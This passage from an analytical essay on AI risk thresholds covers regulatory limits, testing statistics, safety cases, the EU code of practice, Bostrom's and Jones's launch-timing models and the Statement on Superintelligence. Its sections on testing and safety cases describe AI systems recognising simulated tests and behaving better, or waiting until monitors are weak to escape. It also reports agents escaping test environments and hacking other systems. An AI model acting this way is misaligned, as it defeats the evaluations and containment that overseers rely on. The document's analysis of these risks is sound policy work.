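Other regulators set very different limits for large accidents. In a survey cited by Koessler and her co-authors, the acceptable yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Most regulators seem to have copied their figures from another industry or country, and few worked them out from costs and benefits.

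The middle band could matter a great deal for AI, because safety measures take time as well as money. Under an ALARP rule, a frontier developer would have to accept a delay that made its system safer unless the burden of waiting was grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. Ordinary safety rules would then require some slowing without a government-declared pause.

### Limits proposed for AI

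Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed limiting the chance of human extinction from AI to about one in 100 million a year, by analogy with the limits on nuclear reactors. A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, roughly a million times that limit. Even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration put the risk at 0.12% by 2100, which is about 1,500 times the limit if spread evenly over the years.

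Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year is not obviously stricter than ordinary safety rules, though it looks extreme. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's yearly risk of dying in it equals the yearly risk of extinction. A 1% yearly risk is a hundred times the level that British regulators call unacceptable for someone living near a nuclear plant. Russell's limit is a hundred times below the level they call broadly acceptable, which leaves some allowance for the loss of all future generations. With 8 billion people alive, it still allows an average of 80 deaths a year.

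Some existing rules would be far stricter. Dutch nuclear regulators are especially averse to large accidents. Koessler and her co-authors report that, under the Dutch formula, the yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 × N people must be below one in 100,000 × N². Applied to the whole human population, the formula gives a limit of about one in 60 sextillion (a six followed by 22 zeros). Nobody designed it for extinction, and an existing rule can settle little when extended that far.

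In a May 2025 interview with the Guardian, Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns on AI risk, called on companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligence before they build one. He named this probability the "Compton constant" after Arthur Compton, a physicist who approved the first nuclear test after estimating the odds of a runaway reaction at slightly less than one in three million. Tegmark hopes that if several companies calculated the figure and agreed on it, governments would find the political will for global safety rules. But Compton's colleagues could base their estimate on measurements and a theory of how nuclei react. AI researchers have no comparable theory of when a very capable system would escape control, so the companies' figures might just be the expert guesses described earlier, stated more precisely.

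A third proposal puts the burden of proof on developers. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) sets out a plan first made for Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, with thresholds based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. Above a lower "danger threshold", a developer would have to give a regulator affirmative evidence that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. Above an upper threshold, initially 10^24 operations, only a single international consortium could build AI systems. The consortium would set the acceptable level of risk, for which Miotti gives no figure.

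His main objection to the companies' own safety policies is that they treat a system as safe until tests show that it is dangerous. High-risk industries usually do the opposite. His examples of suitable evidence include proof that a developer understands how its system reaches conclusions and that the system cannot deceive people on its own initiative. He concedes that experts do not yet know how to provide such evidence. No developer could therefore have met his condition for proceeding when he wrote it, and until the science improved, it would halt everything above the danger threshold outside the consortium.

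Miotti takes nuclear safety as a model but misreads the American goal. He thinks a developer must show that its reactor has less than a 0.1% chance of raising cancer risk for people nearby. The actual goal is for the reactor to raise their risk by no more than 0.1%. A plant certain to raise its neighbours' cancer risk by 0.05% would meet the actual goal but fail his version.

### What testing can prove

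A developer might try to show that a system meets a limit by running many tests without a failure. If the system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/n, with 95% confidence. At that confidence level, it takes about 300 trials without a failure to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 300 million to show that it is below one in 100 million.

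Even that number is too low if a trial represents a single task, because Russell's limit applies to everything AI does in a year. If AI systems had a million opportunities a year to cause a catastrophe, each would have to go wrong less than once in 100 trillion times, and developers would need 300 trillion clean trials. The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Developers cannot safely give a system a real chance to take over, so they have to simulate one, and a capable system might recognise the simulation and behave better than it would in real use.

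Older industries face the same statistical problem. Confirming the American core-damage goal would take 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, more than all the world's reactors have accumulated. Reactor engineers instead calculate the overall risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, which they can test separately. A safety case for AI could similarly split an untestable claim into several testable ones.

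Suppose a developer wants to show that the yearly chance of its system escaping control is no more than one in 100 million. It argues that the system would try to escape in at most one year in 1,000, that monitors would miss at most one attempt in 1,000, and that outer barriers would fail to contain at most one in 100 of the attempts the monitors missed. These limits multiply to one in 100 million. If a simulation can stand in for a year of use, the developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure for each of the first two claims and 300 for the third. The total is 6,300 trials, compared with 300 million to test the overall limit directly, but it gives somewhat less confidence in the result.

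As in an aircraft, this reduction in risk depends on the barriers failing independently. An AI system capable enough to try to escape may also be capable enough to wait until the monitors are weak. If it could always fool them, the chance would be one in 100,000 a year, a thousand times the limit, even though the developer had done its sums correctly. A regulator reading the safety case would need to examine the assumption of independence more closely than any of the test results.

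Britain already regulates reactors through safety cases, in which operators describe the hazards and argue that they have made the risks as low as reasonably practicable. Behrens and Özcan note that the nuclear regulator judges each plant individually. A safety case can include things that a single probability leaves out, such as how a design limits the damage if a part fails, and it gives a regulator specific claims to challenge. But people judging a reactor's safety case can draw on decades of data about how reactors fail, and no such data would exist for the first safety case for superintelligence.

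### Turning risk limits into capability limits

In a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Koessler and colleagues think governments should develop risk thresholds, but that these thresholds should not yet determine whether a system goes ahead. They compare three kinds of limit. Computing power is easy to measure in advance but a poor guide to danger, so they would use it only to pick out models that need a closer look. A capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, is a better guide and can trigger stronger safeguards. A risk threshold applies to the harm itself, but nobody can estimate that harm reliably.

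Their solution is to use the risk threshold to set the capability threshold. To take invented figures, suppose a government will accept an added chance of one in 10,000 a year that AI enables a mass-casualty biological attack. Analysts expect ten groups a year to try, and think that a model able to guide them through every step would give each group a one in 1,000 chance of success. The total risk is then about 1% a year, a hundred times the limit. Any model that can give such guidance therefore crosses the capability threshold, and its developer may release it only with safeguards that stop 99 attempts in 100. The developer can then test later models for that capability without estimating the number of terrorists each time.

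Koessler and her co-authors see advantages in writing the risk threshold down, even if it is only one of several considerations. A company that must choose its limit in advance cannot decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. Measuring the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units would also show whether the company was spending its safety budget on the smaller danger. When they wrote in 2024, companies seemed to ask mainly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and rarely how likely that harm was. Neglecting likelihood can make a limit too strict or too loose.

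According to the paper, a company could cheat. A company that will lose money if its risk estimate is too high has an incentive to produce a low one, and the uncertainty makes a low estimate easy to defend. Possible remedies include using outside assessors and splitting the estimate among people who each see only one step of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it. Regulators might also need to make their own estimates. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might misuse them.

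Choosing the baseline is another problem. For dangers that exist without AI, Koessler and her co-authors would usually count only the risk that a new model adds. But if a company may assume that its rivals will soon release something equally dangerous, its own model would count as adding almost no risk. Every company could then pass the test by pointing to its rivals, while the total risk kept rising. A regulator that wanted an absolute standard would have to exclude rivals' expected releases from the baseline, or the standard would still depend on what rivals do.

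In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who prefer resilience to restrictions, argue that a forecaster needs either sufficiently similar past cases or a theory that yields a probability, and that extinction from AI has neither. Estimates of its probability therefore rest on personal judgement with no track record. This is a serious objection to Russell's limit and Tegmark's constant. It is less damaging to capability thresholds, which developers can test, although choosing where to set them still requires a view of the risk.

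When nobody can measure the risk, the effect of a limit depends on who has the burden of proof. The limit amounts to a halt if developers must show that the risk is below it, and does nothing if regulators must show that the risk is above it. Reactor regulators before 1975 could not calculate the odds either, and they took a middle course by licensing plants that could withstand a list of accidents, under pessimistic assumptions. They first had to identify every accident that could release dangerous amounts of radiation. Researchers cannot yet claim to have a complete list of the ways the most capable AI could cause serious harm.

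### The EU's code of practice

Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, governments usually define acceptable risk and companies must show that they meet the standard. They also note that governments often introduced these rules only after a disaster. The European Union has legislated for AI before a disaster, but it leaves the definition of acceptable risk largely to the companies.

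The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That is ten times Miotti's upper threshold, so the EU regulates models that he would forbid any company to build. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, but companies that do not sign must still obey the Act.

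Each signatory writes its own risk acceptance criteria and must justify them in a safety framework that it shares with the Commission. The code singles out four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For these, the company must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Probability estimates are optional. This is close to the approach that Koessler and her co-authors recommend, but the code does not require companies to start from a risk threshold, which Koessler and her co-authors think governments are the most legitimate bodies to set.

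The company must then apply its criteria with a safety margin "appropriate" to the risk. The code gives no figure, but the margin must allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that fail to reveal everything the model can do, and people or the model itself getting around the safeguards.

A signatory may go on developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must act before proceeding, for instance by adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market, and then assess the risks again. Companies can meet this condition, partly because each decides what meeting it involves, so two companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model and both follow the code.

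On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can now evaluate a model itself, restrict its access to the European market, and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). Because the code is voluntary, a fine would be for breaking the Act. The Act sets no numerical limit, so to punish a company for accepting too much risk, the Commission would have to argue that the company's criteria or safety margin fell short of the Act's general duty to assess and reduce systemic risks.

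Two reported inquiries may show how far these powers reach. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October 2026 the Commission had asked the companies how they contain and test their models, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

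The escapes bear directly on the safety margin, because they suggest that the companies had overestimated their containment. But some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such testing, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. However, the Act also expects developers of the most capable models to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life. If the lawyers are right, the Commission has little power over dangerous experiments, though it can punish a company for a dangerous product, and the code's rule about development is only a promise. If they are wrong, the Commission will have to decide whether it can overrule a company that tested a model under its own criteria and judged the risk acceptable.

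## Bostrom's and Jones's calculations of how much risk is worth taking

Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year does not account for AI's possible benefits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones include those benefits in their calculations, and on some assumptions they accept risks that no safety regulator would consider. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* drew wide attention to the dangers of AI. He and Jones both apply the comparative standard, and Bostrom also calculates how long it would be worth waiting.

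### Launching now or never

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what launch date would be best for people already alive. In philosophers' terms, he takes a person-affecting view. He leaves for future work an impersonal view, which would also count everyone who might live later. He also sets aside considerations he calls arcane, such as aliens, digital minds and the possibility that the world is a simulation.

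About 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence is dangerous too. Bostrom therefore compares building it to potentially fatal surgery for severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

Bostrom's first model offers only two choices, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would develop rejuvenation medicine and hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people could expect to live another 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

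In general, launching is worth the risk x if x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀), where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. If quality of life also doubled, the acceptable risk would rise to 98.6%.

These figures depend heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the acceptable risk would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. Even 33% is far above most of the expert estimates described earlier, so on this comparison most of those experts should prefer launching superintelligence to never launching it. But hardly anyone proposes never launching it, and Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an indefinite worldwide ban, seem to favour building it eventually.

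### When another year stops being worth it

In the second model, safety research reduces the risk while the world waits. Suppose a launch today would carry a risk p₀, and research cuts the remaining risk by a fraction g each year. The risk after t years is then p(t) = p₀e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g). A person's expected remaining years, if the launch happens at time t, are:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t))/m₁

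The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that would follow. The best launch time is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now.

For example, if the starting risk is 20% and research cuts it by 10% a year, then r is about 0.105, m₀ is 0.025 and m₁ is about 0.0007. The part in brackets comes to about 1.07, and the best wait is 0.67 years, or eight months. The risk at launch is still 18.6%.

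Under this rule, waiting another year is worthwhile only while the fall in catastrophe risk outweighs that year's losses. In the example, the first year of research cuts the risk by about two percentage points. During that year 2.5% of people die, but they had only an 80% chance of surviving a launch, so the loss is also about two percentage points. It is slightly smaller because a few people would die each year even after a successful launch. The gain from waiting shrinks as the risk falls, and after eight months it is smaller than the loss.

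Bostrom's results for other starting risks and rates of safety progress include these:

| Yearly cut in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

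The longest waits are warranted when the starting risk is high and safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow. A long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast, and achieves too little if it is very slow.

In the model, the acceptable risk at launch is (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), which rises as safety research slows. It is about 3% if researchers halve the risk every year, 19% if they cut it by 10% a year, and 69% if they cut it by 1% a year. If the model were used as a condition for proceeding, a developer could therefore launch earlier by showing that its safety research had stalled.

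The results are also very sensitive to the death rate. Bostrom uses 2.5% a year because a constant rate of that size gives people an average of 40 more years. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, and most of them will die decades from now. A constant 2.5% moves many of those deaths into the next few years, when a pause might happen. With a constant rate of 1%, Bostrom's formula would give a wait of about eight and a half years in the example instead of eight months. Carlsmith used 0.75% in his rougher calculation, which is one reason he finds a few years of delay easy to justify.

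### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. He first applies a discount rate of 3% a year, so that people care less about benefits the further away they are. This reduces the value of the extra centuries and favours waiting. Assuming that life after the launch is twice as good favours launching sooner, but only up to a point. However good the future is, people still want to raise their chance of reaching it, so a high enough risk always justifies some delay as long as research is reducing it.

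Bostrom also allows for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once, which suggests that each extra year is worth a little less than the one before. By a measure he takes from health economics, a life 35 times as long is worth only about 14 times as much, which would lower the acceptable risk in his opening comparison from 97% to about 93%.

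For safety research that cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best waits change as follows, with each row keeping the assumptions of the rows above it:

| Assumption added | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
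| Life twice as good | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Caution about long lives | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

In every version of Bostrom's calculation, the best choice is to launch at once if the starting risk is 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and to wait at least six years if it is 50%. For readers who share the more pessimistic estimates, the paper therefore supports a pause longer than most governments would consider, despite its reputation as a case for speed.

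### Whose interests set the date

The best launch date differs from person to person. In Bostrom's model, a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that superintelligence would bring, so waiting another year barely reduces that person's life expectancy. An 80-year-old with a 6% chance of dying each year loses much more by waiting. If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, then under the rule the 80-year-old should accept a launch at a risk of about 36%, while the 20-year-old should wait as long as the risk keeps falling. People who are poor or miserable also have more to gain from a better future and less to lose.

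Prioritarian ethical theories give extra weight to benefits for the worst off. Bostrom thinks this favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick cannot wait for better odds. It would favour a later launch if people have already had a full life by about 70, since further years would then add little and an early launch would mainly endanger the young. Bostrom rejects this view, partly because old people do not seem to share it. In one study, over two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or more would trade away no more than a month out of twelve to spend the rest in excellent health.

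### Fast development, then a brief pause

In the models so far, developers could launch superintelligence today, and safety research always advances at the same rate. Bostrom's next model drops both assumptions and splits the timeline into two phases. The first lasts until developers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he uses more or less interchangeably with superintelligence. The second is a deliberate pause between building AGI and deploying it widely.

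He expects safety research to speed up sharply at the start of the pause, when researchers can study the real system and get its help. In his scenarios, risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for the following five years, and 2% from then on.

In one scenario, AGI is five years away and research cuts the risk by 10% a year until then. If a launch today would carry a 50% risk, the risk when AGI arrives is about 30%. The first 0.3 years of a pause cut it to 21%, and the next year cuts it to 15%. Progress then slows, and the best choice is to launch after a total pause of 1.3 years. With a starting risk of 20%, the best pause is under four months and the risk at launch is about 8%.

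If developers can also reach AGI sooner, doing so is often the best choice in the model. In the case with a 20% starting risk, the best plan is to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 10%. This brings the benefits four years earlier but adds about two percentage points of risk. Bostrom uses the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" to sum up the advice to reach AGI quickly and then take time before launching it.

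The advice depends on the burst of safety progress, whose rates he assumed. The model also includes only catastrophes that happen at launch. A system capable enough to be worth studying might escape while researchers study it, and AI agents have already escaped from test environments at two frontier developers. If building AGI is a large part of the danger, hurrying to build it looks much worse.

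In another version of the model, nobody knows the starting risk, which could be anything from 1% to 99%. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In a different scenario, testing shortens the pause by two years and slightly raises the risk. The decision to launch then depends on a run of test results, so no one can fix the date in advance. Bostrom adds that tests have value only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

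### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom doesn't recommend a particular policy, because real governments cannot simply choose a launch date. He lists ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could raise the risk. He shares Carlsmith's worries about oppressive enforcement, longer exposure to other dangers and an overhang of held-back progress, and adds others. A pause that came too early might achieve nothing and leave people unwilling to try again. If warnings went unheeded and no disaster followed, the people who gave them could be discredited. A campaign for a pause might also provoke AI companies into playing down the danger and sidelining their own safety researchers.

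A pause could also move AI development somewhere worse. Work might continue in secret or in countries that care less about safety. If the rules exempted national security, armed forces might take over projects from civilian companies, which would reduce public oversight and make it more likely that someone would use AI to seize power. Countries that signed a treaty might cheat, or accuse one another of cheating and start fighting.

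Even a pause that everybody obeyed would have drawbacks. People could go on misusing existing AI, without better AI to protect against it. A recession could make people more hostile to one another, and the pause could become permanent by default. Bostrom gives no probabilities for these drawbacks, so they can't be subtracted from the benefits of waiting in his models. He also mentions a possible benefit, which is that governments that refused to pause might fund more safety research instead.

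How likely these problems are depends on who does the pausing. Bostrom is most comfortable with a pause in which the leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new regulator, and it ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks any lead today is only a few months, while the best pause in many of his scenarios is more than a year. For a pause that long, the company would have to persuade its rivals to stop too, or a government would have to step in.

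A government moratorium can last longer, but it is more likely to create bureaucracy, lead to a military takeover or outlast its usefulness. Letting developers proceed once they meet a safety standard might be better in theory, though Bostrom doubts that officials could write the standard precisely enough. An international ban with effective verification would close the military loophole but leave nowhere for development to continue. He sees more promise in a limited deal between the United States and China if their projects were almost equally advanced. Both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

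### Jones on growth and extinction

Jones counts economic growth as a benefit of AI, while Bostrom's models include growth only as a better quality of life. The simpler of two models in Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) assumes that AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a chance of extinction, δ, for each year that society uses it. Society should keep using AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches 10% divided by δ. A year of life for an American is worth about $250,000, or six times average annual consumption.

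As people get richer, they have more to lose and less need of extra money. The curvature of the utility function, written γ, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is 2 or more, wellbeing approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

If δ is 1%, society should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If γ is 1, this happens after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached 33%. If γ is 2, it happens after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. If δ is 2%, a year of life is already worth too much to justify the risk, so society shouldn't use the AI at all. Jones stresses that he made up both values of δ.

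In his second model, the whole risk comes at once when society adopts AI. He works out the highest risk worth accepting, with and without a medical benefit that halves the death rate and so doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years:

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
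| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies little risk, because wellbeing is already close to its maximum. Longer lives justify much more risk. People would be accepting one risk of death to reduce another, so it hardly matters that extra money adds less and less to wellbeing.

For a government that thinks γ is about 2, the median estimate in the 2023 survey, 5%, is almost exactly at the limit if AI brings only growth. The mean, 16%, is well over that limit but well under the one that applies if AI also doubles lifespans. Jones and Bostrom therefore agree that the most important factor is how much longer AI would let people live. A government would need medical researchers as well as AI experts to estimate that.

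In this second model, the only choice is between using AI and never using it. Jones accepts that it may be better to wait until safety research can reduce the risk no further, and to apply his limits then. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to allow pauses. In 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind the paper's results on pausing. In the corrected version, a pause is best in some cases.

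### What reducing the risk is worth

A later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), assumes that AI development goes ahead and estimates what a safer outcome is worth. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to the average person, more than annual US GDP per person.

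In the baseline case, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, half of which could be avoided by spending money. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable risk. On these assumptions, the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount to spend averages 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the simulations it is zero, mostly because the risk is tiny or spending hardly reduces it.

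If the risk is 0.1% and Jones's other baseline figures are unchanged, the optimal amount to spend is zero. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration put the risk at 0.12% by 2100, so they could accept all of Jones's economics and still refuse to pay. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who discussed the paper at a conference, praised its boldness but stressed the "huge uncertainty" about its parameters.

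Jones's paper is about spending on safety, but its comparison of AI with the covid-19 pandemic also suggests what a slower path might be worth. Faced with a death rate of about 0.3%, Americans slowed economic activity and gave up nearly 4% of GDP. A pause in AI would also reduce output, and judging by his figures, the loss could be worth bearing if the pause reduced the risk enough.

### When future generations count

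Bostrom reached a very different conclusion about delay in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". The paper took the impersonal view, on which, as he now summarises it, even very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk. This is because delay wastes only part of the future that extinction would destroy entirely. If civilisation could last a billion years, a million-year delay would lose only 0.1% of that time, so it would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.1 percentage points.

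On this view, the main danger of waiting is that something else destroys civilisation first. A 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom cites, implies that society should wait as long as safety research reduces the risk from AI faster than this background risk accumulates. Carlsmith put the background risk at 0.1% a year. At that rate, if the risk from AI starts at 20% and research cuts it by 10% a year, society would wait about 29 years and launch at a risk just under 1%. For the same starting risk and research, Bostrom's person-affecting model gives a wait of eight months and a launch risk of 18.6%.

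Most of the dispute between advocates of speed and of delay could therefore remain even if they agreed on every fact about AI. But concern for the future doesn't always favour caution. Jones finds that giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk if AI only raises consumption. If AI also halves death rates, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because all later generations would enjoy longer lives. That figure is partly due to his assumption that lower death rates make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a stable population, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%. Both figures compare using AI with never using it, so they aren't evidence against a delay that only postpones the longer lives.

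In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that democratic governments can't use the impersonal view as a guide because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people now alive. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones's spending model supports the same conclusion. Valuing just one future generation the size of today's population raises his baseline for spending from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%.

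### Replies to Bostrom

Bostrom also posted his paper on the forum LessWrong, where several readers attacked its assumption that superintelligence is almost the only route to long lives. He accepts that a breakthrough against ageing could come from weaker AI or ordinary medicine. If people expected such a breakthrough to cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, he says, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would lead to no more deaths than waiting less than ten years without the breakthrough. He never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, though it could overturn his case for a short wait. Other readers pointed out that his models treat death as the worst outcome, although a tyrant who controlled superintelligence could make people's lives worse than death.

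The ethics drew stronger objections. One commenter under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that counting healthy years leaves out other things existing people want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Another called the person-affecting view "deeply sociopathic" as a basis for public decisions, and said that earlier generations who followed it would have staked everything on slim chances of immortality and probably driven humanity extinct. A third replied that most people do care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends, and cited falling birth rates as evidence. Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse the view as a complete ethical theory, but thinks it could be part of a better one.

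Readers also disputed whether anyone may take such a gamble for other people. A heart patient can refuse an operation, but nobody could opt out of the effects of a failed superintelligence, even in countries that had no say in building it. The first commenter complained that the paper gives the patient's decision to a planner who adds up everyone's healthy years. Bostrom replied that working out the consequences of a choice doesn't settle who should make it, and that the real decision will probably come from a process that is neither ideal nor fully legitimate. His reply is a fair defence of the calculation, but it doesn't give a government the authority to act on the result, and a gamble with a high average life expectancy could still be imposed on a 20-year-old who wanted to wait.

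Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, counts the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58, and Bostrom's model implies that people his age should usually want an earlier launch than the young do, but Häggström worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

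## The Statement on Superintelligence: scientific consensus and public consent

Bostrom's calculations leave open who should decide when superintelligence is safe enough to build. In October 2025 a large and varied group of people signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control. The ban would apply from the start, so the statement sets conditions for proceeding but none for slowing.

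The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit whose president is Max Tegmark. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch of the statement on 22 October. FLI's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists signatories who rarely agree. They include Geoffrey Hinton; Yoshua Bengio, the most cited AI scientist; Steve Bannon, the right-wing broadcaster; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; evangelical leaders; and five Nobel laureates. An early FLI count gave 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The total passed 100,000 before the end of 2025.

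### From a six-month pause to a conditional ban

In March 2023 the same institute published an open letter asking AI developers to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 33,700 people signed it, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. The organisers wanted developers to use the time to write shared safety rules, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused to pause. No leading developer announced a pause.

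The 2023 proposal named a model and a period, so outsiders could have judged fairly easily whether a company was complying. But development would have restarted after the pause whether or not anyone had made it safer. The campaign group PauseAI rejects a fixed six months for that reason. Its *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* proposes a pause of no set length, until there is broad consensus that people know how to develop frontier AI safely, "technically, and democratically speaking". Those conditions roughly match the 2025 statement's, but PauseAI would apply them to large general models now, while the statement applies them only to superintelligence.

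In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains why he signed the 2025 statement after declining to sign the 2023 letter. He thinks the letter did lasting damage, because opponents still use it to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI. He reads the new statement narrowly, as a call for nobody to take an action with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. He points out that its loudest critics didn't expect superintelligence for years, so by their own forecasts the ban would barely affect AI development in the meantime.

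Under that reading, someone must still recognise the dangerous training run in advance, which gets harder as AI does more of the research. The definition of superintelligence is also unsettled. The statement requires a system to significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", while Hardin's press release uses "most cognitive tasks". A system that beat everyone at science and programming but ran a business badly might be banned under the press release's definition but not the statement's.

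### What would count as scientific consensus

The answer could depend on which scientists a government asked. A panel drawn from the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration might be satisfied quickly, while one drawn from the concerned participants might never be. A low estimate of the risk can also reflect doubt that anyone will build superintelligence soon, however. People who work on AI differ from the public too. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the poll that FLI released with the statement, 52% of those who worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development. The sample of 2,000 adults can't have included many of them, but the figure suggests that polling the profession could produce a very different answer from polling academics who study AI risk.

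"Broad" consensus presumably means less than unanimity. If 95% of qualified scientists thought superintelligence was safe, and a government picked a panel of 40 qualified scientists at random, there would be only a 13% chance that all 40 agreed it was safe, but a 95% chance that at least 36 did. A rule of unanimity would let one dissenting member keep the ban in place, which is one reason Carlsmith is wary of requiring near-universal agreement.

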